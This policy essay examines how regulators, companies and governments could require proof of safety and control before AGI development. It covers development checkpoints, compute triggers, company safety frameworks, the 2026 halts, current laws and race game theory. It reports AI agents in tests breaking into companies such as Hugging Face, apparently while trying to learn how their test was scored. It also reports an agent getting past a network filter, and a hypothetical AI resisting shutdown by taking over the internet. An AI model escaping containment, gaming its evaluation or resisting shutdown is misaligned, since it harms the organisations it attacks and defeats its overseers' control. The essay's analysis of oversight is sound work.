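A trial can also fail to reveal how big an effect will be. Critch and Russell imagine an advice chatbot whose users report large benefits during a six-month test. Later, more than half of people in their twenties use it. Groups of friends all get the same advice to distance themselves from whatever is stressing them, and they leave their jobs and universities together. Nobody predicted this because the test had not recruited groups of friends.

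Both stories are invented. The nearest real case Critch and Russell give is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many companies together wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes. People were able to reverse that damage.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, organise and resist, and he thinks the expectation of AGI could cause serious social conflict before it arrives. Russell says in Lrytas' *Ekspertas* (2026) that young people in particular already reject AI that takes over answering, deciding and planning, because it diminishes them. People are therefore less likely to lose power smoothly than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. But strikes and protests work best while employers and governments still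 need people, so the resistance would have to come early.

### What a regulator could check

A usable test needs evidence that somebody can inspect before development goes further. The table compares four possible requirements.

| Requirement | What a regulator could inspect | How it could fail later |
|---|---|---|
| Income support in law | The statute, its funding, and payments that already reach people | A later government cuts the payments |
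| Limits on who may command the system | Records of orders, and staged attempts to give forbidden ones | The people in charge change the rules or conspire |
| Public consent | The result of a vote on a published plan | People change their minds when it is too late |
| Human authority in named institutions | Drills without AI, and planted errors for officials to catch | Officials lose their skills or stop checking |

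Income support is the easiest to verify, and a rich enough economy could afford it. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and pays 60 of it in wages. If AI replaced every worker and output stayed the same, making up the lost wages would take 60 per cent of output. If output rose tenfold, as in the first of the six futures, it would take 6 per cent.

But people would then depend on the government for nearly everything. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution only moves the problem, because the state gains economic leverage over its citizens just when it needs them least. Giving people shares in AI companies might not protect them for long either. English landowners were in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs as it went on.

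Income support also fits badly with Russell's rule that the developer carries the burden of proof. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the work of managing a gradual loss of control after development, in how society adopts AI and meets people's economic needs. A developer that can do research on control still can't pass a welfare law, so a parliament that failed to act could delay even a safe AGI. The societal condition would therefore have to bind governments as well as companies.

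Limits on how people can command the system would directly address the concentration of power. A regulator could require people from several independent bodies to approve any major order. It could also have auditors pose as the chief executive and tell the system to hide something from the board, to test whether it obeys. These limits would not address job losses or enfeeblement.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* also demands public consent. A vote can show whether people accept the risk, but not whether the effects will be good. One country's voters also can't consent for everyone else AGI would affect.

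The requirement of human authority comes closest to addressing Kulveit and colleagues' concern. A law could reserve final decisions for people in the courts, the legislature, the armed forces and the bodies that run elections. The law would achieve little if judges approved whatever the AI recommended. If officials accept 10,000 recommendations in a row, the AI may be excellent, or the officials may not be reading them. A regulator could find out which by planting errors, as airport security agencies do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If judges missed 40 of 100 planted errors, their authority would be largely a formality. Regular drills without AI would show whether the staff could still run the institution.

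Rules like these make institutions slower, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the temptation to evade them to grow as people give up more benefits by following them. A country that kept human generals might also lose a war to one that didn't. Even so, human authority and limits on command deserve the most weight, because people who keep both can repair the rest, for example by voting to raise a government benefit that is too low. Without influence, they couldn't stop a government from taking away even a generous benefit.

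### Predicting effects that nobody has seen

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the main difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. AI's effect on jobs is a good example. Nearly half of American workers use AI, yet economists with monthly payroll records still can't determine how much of the fall in young people's employment it caused. A regulator predicting the effect in 2022 would have known far less.

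One response is to check more than once. AAAI (2025), a report on AI research whose ethics and safety chapter Russell co-chaired, leaves open whether developers should address these issues during design, just before deployment or continuously during use. A regulator could first allow a system in a few professions or regions and extend its use only if the results were good. This approach works only while people can still withdraw the system, and Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct.

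Another objection is that no earlier technology had to pass such a test. Nobody asked the inventors of the printing press, the car or the internet to show that society would benefit, and the requirement might well have stopped all three. One partial precedent is Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993, which requires officials to give considerable weight to the benefit to society when they decide whether to allow the release of a genetically modified organism. They have approved very few, which gives the objection some support.

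People also disagree about what counts as positive, as the dispute over basic income showed. AAAI's chapter concedes that moral philosophers argue over what "beneficial" means.

The best reply to all three objections is to confine the condition to irreversible harms. A developer would have to show only that people could still undo the effects, not that the effects will be good. Supporters and opponents of basic income can both want the freedom to change the policy later. The regulator would need to judge whether voters could still respond to job losses, without forecasting how many jobs will disappear. The lack of precedent would matter less, because people could regulate cars and the internet after seeing what they did. In 2023, Critch and Russell similarly called for institutions to assess whether humanity can still shut down or redirect what they call "the algorithmic economy".

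A condition this narrow would not cover most unemployment, inequality or loss of purpose, unless they became severe enough to stop people from governing themselves. Legislatures would have to handle those problems as they do the effects of trade or earlier automation. The societal condition would no longer serve anyone who supports it mainly to protect jobs.

It can also be hard to decide whether a harm is reversible. Mint reports Russell's example of AI systems that take over the internet to avoid being shut down. People could still switch the internet off, but the collapse of supply chains might cost tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps kill millions of people. If so, society would have very little choice about whether to stop the systems.

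Many small, reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible change. A firm can rehire its staff, and a school can bring back handwritten essays. A regulator would therefore need limits on the combined effect of such steps. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the proportion of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. They list as an open research question how weak human influence can become before people can no longer recover it. Until this is known, any limit will be partly a guess. A regulator has good reason to set it low, because people can relax a limit that is too strict but may not be able to recover from one that is too loose.

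## Setting the checkpoint: stage, trigger and enforcement

A regulator that has decided what evidence to demand must also decide when to demand it. Before training there is no model to test, and by the time a model is ready for release it may already have done harm inside the company. The regulator also needs a way to tell which models to check, and some power over a developer that goes ahead without meeting its demands.

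### Where in development to require proof

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, supposes that the US government has moved all AGI development into a single project of its own. She would make the project stop at four points in the life of each model:

1. before pre-training, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text,
2. after pre-training but before post-training, which turns the raw network into an assistant or agent,
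3. before internal deployment, when staff begin to use the model for research or other work, and
4. before each expansion of the model's permissions, such as a connection to the internet.

At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case to a board of experts, and work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Companies also need a checkpoint before release, and the table includes one.

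| Checkpoint | Evidence available | Dangers it can catch | Dangers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Plans, security arrangements, forecasts from smaller models | Theft of the model, escape during training | Abilities that nobody forecast |
| After pre-training | Tests of the raw network | Unexpected knowledge, for example of weapons | Skills and habits that post-training adds |
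| Before internal deployment | Tests of the finished model | Sabotage of research, misuse by staff, AI research that outruns supervision | Harm during training or testing |
| Before new permissions | Tests, and the record of use so far | Harm that needs the new access | Harm through access the model already has |
| Before release | Tests, and the record of internal use | Misuse by customers, effects on very large numbers of people | Everything that goes wrong inside the company |

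Refusing permission costs the developer least before pre-training, because it has not yet paid for the training run. This is also the only checkpoint that can prevent a dangerous model from existing, which is what Russell wants for systems that people could not control. But the evidence is weakest at this stage. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. A regulator who demanded full proof before pre-training would probably also force a pause.

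After pre-training, testers at least have a model to examine. But post-training now includes a lot of reinforcement learning, which is probably the source of much of an agent's persistence. A test that finds no problems in the pre-trained model is therefore weak evidence about the agent the developer will make from it.

The checkpoint before internal deployment addresses a danger that a rule applied only at release would miss. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes how an AI system used heavily in a company's research could manipulate the training of its successors, or the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. The company might already have trained the next system by the time it applied for permission to release the first.

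The incidents of 2026 suggest that testing needs a checkpoint of its own. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar accidents during tests at three other developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse hacked a company because an outside testing firm had misconfigured the model's internet access. Google's Gemini got into three companies during a test of its cyberattack skills, twice by using credentials it found in a public repository and once by guessing passwords. Every later checkpoint depends on tests like these, which often require testers to give the model dangerous tools. The developer should therefore have to show that its containment works before it begins testing.

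Experts used to focus on release. In 2023 *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues) asked 92 specialists which of 50 safety practices AGI companies should adopt, and 51 replied, including Russell. Assessing risk before deployment had the highest average agreement. Assessing risk before training ranked 13th, pausing when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities ranked 16th, and treating internal deployment like external deployment ranked 45th. On average, respondents agreed more than they disagreed with every practice, including those ranked low. Models in 2023 mostly answered questions in a chat window. They now write code for the companies that build them, so the ranking looks out of date.

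Even well-placed checkpoints can't catch a danger that arises between them. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any technical employee halt a training run immediately, as workers on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord. The employee would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. One designated person would carry out the order and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it could talk them out of halting the run. She acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power, but an unjustified halt of an hour would do little harm compared with the kind of accident the power is meant to prevent.

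### What should trigger a check

The simplest trigger is the computing power used in training. Engineers estimate it for pre-training as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A network with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nine times the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk (10²⁵), but slightly below the 10²⁶ in California's law. A regulator can do this calculation from the developer's plans, before training begins.

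But a fixed number goes out of date. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, someone could train an equally capable model below the European threshold in a little over two years. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning and the extra computing power a finished model can use to reason for longer.

Developers have tried to account for better algorithms by measuring "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that OpenAI's framework required new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. Over a 1,024-fold increase, these rules would produce ten, five and three rounds of tests, respectively. But each developer has to estimate the gain from its own algorithms,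 and outsiders can't easily check that estimate.

A trigger based on capability measures what matters, but it can't be applied until there is a model to test. It can also take a long time to detect that some thresholds have been crossed. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself includes making a full generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". A company that waited to confirm this would have spent those months building more capable systems.

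It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed other capability thresholds. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with real people would be better evidence, but the company has more powerful models by the time the trials finish. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the next threshold in its policy at the time. It admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

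A regulator could also use autonomy as the trigger, judged by how long a system acts without approval, what it can reach, and whether it can copy itself. The developer chooses much of this, so an inspector can check permissions and approval steps before anyone switches the system on. But a model may gain access that nobody gave it, as the agents that reached Hugging Face did.

Developers are not always as strict as Russell, who treats self-copying as a red line. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to replicate and survive independently as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company made it a reason only for further tests, because it had decided that the ability, at the level it had in mind, did not justify those safeguards.

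Using several triggers together is safer than relying on one. Hastings-Woodhouse would require reports at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. She would also set the capability level for reporting well below the level for stopping. For example, if a developer must stop when a model can take over a corporate network unaided, it might have to report when the model can do half the steps. This margin helps only if capability grows gradually, because there is no warning if a model passes both levels in one training run.

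### Rules that developers write for themselves

AI companies currently decide mostly for themselves when to stop, using frontier safety frameworks. In these published documents, a company names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and says which safeguards it will have in place when a model reaches that threshold. If the safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to hold the model back.

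*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, examines how firm these promises are. The team scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process each count for a quarter of the total. A practice scores 0 per cent if the framework doesn't mention it and 100 per cent if it is exemplary, and a commitment worded as "we may" scores less than one worded as "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results.

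Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most of them could do much better without developing new practices.

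No company scored above 50 per cent for a clear policy of stopping development when safeguards fall short, and eight of the 12 scored 25 per cent or less. Of the four that reached 50, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its most dangerous level but did not say whether it would withdraw models already in use. Anthropic promised to pause training but was vaguer about deployment. Meta would stop only for a model that "uniquely" made a catastrophe possible, so it could continue if a rival's model was equally dangerous. xAI wrote that it "may" shut a system down temporarily. Most of the companies did much better at describing who decides whether a model goes ahead than at committing to stop.

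The companies' plans for treating risk were weakest on safeguards against loss of control, the danger that concerns Russell most. The median score for these safeguards was 6 per cent, and companies tended to describe research they hoped to do.

These scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a careless one could score well by promising a lot. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational, since other industries took decades to develop these practices. Even so, a vague rule creates a practical problem, because nobody outside the company can tell whether the company has broken it.

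Companies can also rewrite their rules. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once gave the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress, but now mentions only acceleration from "historical rates".

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

The SaferAI study scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. The original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels based on what a model could do. If capabilities advanced faster than the safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

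The pledge always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe as widening over time. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy on, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

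Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. The strictest measures became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will promote but does not promise to follow alone. It still commits itself to delaying development in two situations:

- It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
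- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument. It will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good.

"Highly capable" means roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which is a high bar. Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which a halt would be most useful.

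Anthropic's main reason is that a company that pauses alone lets the least careful developers set the pace and loses its own ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said in its February announcement that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company can't provide some of the safeguards by itself. For instance, the research organisation RAND judges that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Williams and Freund add that a company facing a costly pause at a threshold has an incentive not to admit reaching it.

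The argument from competition is serious and is also the main objection to any halt by a single company. The argument from ambiguity is weaker, because a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer requires it to wait if tests can't show whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic itself followed that rule in May 2025, when it adopted stronger safeguards against biological weapons without being sure that its models required them.

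Critics mostly object to the loss of a firm commitment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and worry that other companies will weaken their own rules and use Anthropic as an excuse. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post apparently by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors did not make similar commitments. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought the pledge was binding.

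In place of the pledge, Anthropic promises to publish nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. The company writes these reports itself, and at first it required outside review only in narrow circumstances. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

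Williams and Freund came round to a more favourable view because they think it is better for Anthropic to admit a constraint than to maintain a promise it would break under pressure. That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it also implies that a company's own promise could not have enforced the control condition once enforcement became expensive.

### The halts of 2026

Developers stopped work several times in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. In mid-July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected an intruder in its systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible and had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated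 from one another. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how their test was scored. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI identified its agents as the cause.

OpenAI then paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). After finding three break-ins of its own, Anthropic halted outside cyberattack tests and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

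Meanwhile, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a model it was preparing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack in its framework. This is roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced cyberattack requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full abilities.

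This did not necessarily breach OpenAI's framework, which requires a halt at the Critical level only until the company has specified safeguards it considers sufficient. In practice, reaching the threshold led OpenAI to add safeguards, and customers began to get the model 27 days after the first warning. Refusing customers' dangerous requests does little to prevent another accident like the one at Hugging Face.

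On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the escaped agent, while AP linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Three days later, it was reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor model that had exceeded its authority in tests. The model had been due for release in October, and OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns.

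The most recent halt was announced on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November. He attributed the delay to a higher safety standard and said that no incident had prompted it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. This wait is in effect a checkpoint before internal deployment, but it is useful only if someone examines the model during those days and can extend the wait.

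| Halt | Trigger | Length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training for release, August | Break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI's decision |
| OpenAI, some internal work on GPT-6 Astra, August | Possible Critical cyberattack ability | Until the work met stricter controls | OpenAI's judgement that its controls were sufficient |
| OpenAI, training and tool use, September | Agents escaping restrictions | No fixed length | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
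| OpenAI, release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | No fixed length | No published test |
| Anthropic, pre-training of next model, November | Anthropic's higher safety standard | At least six weeks | Amodei's satisfaction with progress |

In every case, the company that built the model decided when to stop and what would be enough to start again. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". As of December 2026, the delay is still running, and outsiders have no published measure for judging whether that progress is enough.

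The halts are still good evidence against the claim that no AI company will ever slow down. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its stock-market debut. Amodei puts the usual American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it if Chinese developers kept going. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Nobody has reported how many of those issues were serious. But the company found them after training several generations of powerful models, and a checkpoint before pre-training could have required it to look earlier.

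Self-enforcement also depends on companies finding and admitting their own failures. Google's break-ins happened in May, but the company didn't disclose them until September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. A rule that halts training after an incident can't work if the developer doesn't report the incident for four months.

### What the law requires

Some governments now require the documents that companies used to publish voluntarily, but hardly any require a developer to prove anything to an outsider before it trains or releases a model.

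| Law or agreement | Main duty | Outside approval before development | Outside approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report to the EU's AI Office | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | No | No |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | No | No |
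| China, 2023 measures on generative AI | Pass a security assessment and register public services | No | Yes, mainly concerning content |

The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice come closest to Russell's condition in their wording. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by signing the Code, under which they send their safety frameworks to the AI Office. Signatories also promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they themselves have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The AI Office can demand information and can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, so its strongest powers apply after the model has reached the market.

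California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use as well. Each violation of the framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which would mean little to a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The SaferAI study notes that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. The law also gives developers a reason to make weaker commitments, because one that writes "may" instead of "will" is harder to fine.

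New York's legislature went further in 2025 by passing the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than either state law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for them. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could usefully tell the public that a company had ignored its own rules, but the accord gives nobody the power to stop a training run. Even the government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 earlier in the year came only after release.

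Russell often answers the objection that regulation would let China win by saying that China regulates AI more strictly. According to Mint, he said in November 2026 that Chinese AI companies must pass government tests to get the licences they operate under, whereas the United States has only "a few state-specific disclosure requirements".

He is broadly right about release. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The measures call this filing, but a company can't legally launch without it, so "licence" is a fair description of the effect.

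The comparison supports Russell's condition much less than it seems to, because the tests mainly cover what a chatbot says. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that violates "core socialist values". It requires at least 90 per cent of a sample of answers to be acceptable. Passing would be almost no evidence that people could switch the model off. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese company could train an AGI and use it internally without applying for anything under these rules. China provides a precedent for requiring approval before release, but not for requiring proof of control before development.

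In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that would apply earlier in development. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and so rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. He wants companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release.

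That would put legal checkpoints at nearly all the stages Hastings-Woodhouse lists. But Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". Under his proposal, regulators would block a model when they judge its risk unacceptable. Russell would block it unless the developer had shown the risk to be acceptable. The two rules give the same result when the evidence is clear. When nobody can tell how dangerous a model is, which has been the usual situation so far, Amodei's rule could let the developer go ahead, while Russell's would make the developer wait.

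## Getting competing companies and countries to wait

A developer can agree with Russell that AGI should wait and still keep building it, because its rivals won't stop just because it does. If a rival loses control of a system, the developer that waited suffers along with everyone else. If the rival's system works, the developer that waited has lost its customers without preventing any harm. A law can solve this problem within one country by binding every company. No law binds both American and Chinese developers, so for both countries to halt, both governments must expect to gain from it.

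### When racing is the best reply

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of capability and gives some of it up to take precautions. The team with the most left over builds the first AI, and the fewer precautions it took, the likelier a disaster. Suppose that one team's capability is 0.6 and its rival's is 0.5, that both know this, and that neither gains anything if the other wins. The rival can keep its full 0.5 by taking no precautions, so the leader can give up only 0.1 without falling behind, which in this model leaves a 90 per cent chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams, and more hostility between them, can increase the danger. Knowing more about one another's progress can also increase it, so openness may not calm a race.

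Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. A country gets a payoff of 1 if it builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, and both get −*C* if either loses control. If the countries fear losing control enough, a moratorium can be in each country's own interest.

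The table applies their formulas to two equally capable countries, assuming the loser of the race gets nothing. A superintelligence built by a racing country has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control, and one built by a pausing country has none. If only one country races, it finishes first 82 per cent of the time. When *C* is 1, for example, racing against a pausing rival is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.57.

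| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if *C* = 1 | Payoff if *C* = 5 | Payoff if *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Pause | Race | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Race | Race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gets it 0.57 instead of 0.50 if the rival pauses, and 0.28 instead of 0.06 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 0.28 each, although they would have got 0.50 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

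When *C* is 5, a country should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether each government trusts the other to stop. When *C* is 10, a country should pause whatever its rival does. Under the formulas, mutual restraint becomes stable when *C* reaches about 1.6, and pausing alone becomes rational when it reaches about 8.9.

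An unequal race is harder to stop. Suppose one country would finish first 88 per cent of the time if both were equally cautious. This leader should pause, whatever the follower does, once *C* reaches about 1.4. But the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, and it should do so until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, which is what American opponents of a halt fear.

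### Testing the assumptions

The hopeful conclusion depends heavily on what counts as a pause. In this model, two countries that pause still build superintelligence, but more carefully, and one of them wins safely. This assumes a solution to the control problem. Under Russell's condition or the *Statement on Superintelligence*, neither country would build superintelligence until somebody had such a solution. If neither builds it during the pause, and each values the status quo at 0, mutual restraint becomes stable only when *C* reaches about 5.7. Countries that expect to share the benefits later would accept a halt at a lower value of *C*.

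A country then has little reason to pause alone. In the original model, a country that pauses alone might still finish first and so prevent its rival from building the dangerous version. A country that has really stopped can't finish first. It faces the same 15 per cent risk from its rival and has given up its own chance of winning, so it does better to race however high *C* is, unless its racing makes the rival more reckless. Self-interest can still support an agreement to stop.

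Roussel and colleagues vary how bad a loss of control would be but fix its probability at 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers. Governments probably disagree more about the probability than about the severity. A leader who thinks the probability is 1 per cent, and who expects the same gain in speed from racing, should accept their kind of mutual pause only if *C* is at least 38. That is not an excessive value for the death of everyone in the country, so even a fairly sceptical leader could have reason to agree. But a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary would refuse at any value of *C*, and Russell told NDTV that President Trump considers the whole story about AI's risks a hoax.

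Winning may also matter less than the table assumes. If the loser of a safe race still got 30 per cent of the winner's benefit, for instance from new medicines, the threshold for stable restraint would fall from 1.6 to 0.8.

The United States and China may be pursuing different goals. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that participants in a 2025 roundtable cautioned against treating the two countries' competition as simple or symmetric. American companies emphasise breakthroughs at the frontier, while China's "AI Plus" strategy focuses more on spreading AI through existing industries. A government with those priorities has less to lose from a halt to frontier development. However, some Chinese companies also have frontier ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53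 billion of investment.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which suggests that this fear can also fade. They also expect restraint to be less stable if a third or fourth country can build superintelligence. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its writers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the moratorium. But anyone can check the payoffs, and the results for *C* = 1 don't support the campaign's case.

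### A draft agreement between governments

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is probably the most detailed plan for a joint halt. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council on which each would have a veto. Other countries would have a strong reason to join, because members would not sell AI chips to non-members. The treaty would mainly limit the computing power used in training.

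| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer hands over its code and data for review, uses only listed methods, and gets written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the ceiling. People could keep using such models, but developers could not legally train new ones above the ceiling. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

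The limits would mean little if a country could train models in secret, so most of the treaty concerns chips:

1. Within 120 days, each country finds every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and places it in a declared facility.
2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and countries give 14 days' notice before moving any.
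3. Inspectors at each facility check what the chips are doing. They can use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun declared work to see whether the results match.
4. If a country suspects a secret site, it can request a challenge inspection. Once the Council approves, the host country has 24 hours to open the site.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. At half their maximum speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

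Tracking new chips should be the easiest part. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Taiwan could hardly sign a China-led treaty in the usual way, but it already allows international inspections of its nuclear plants without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

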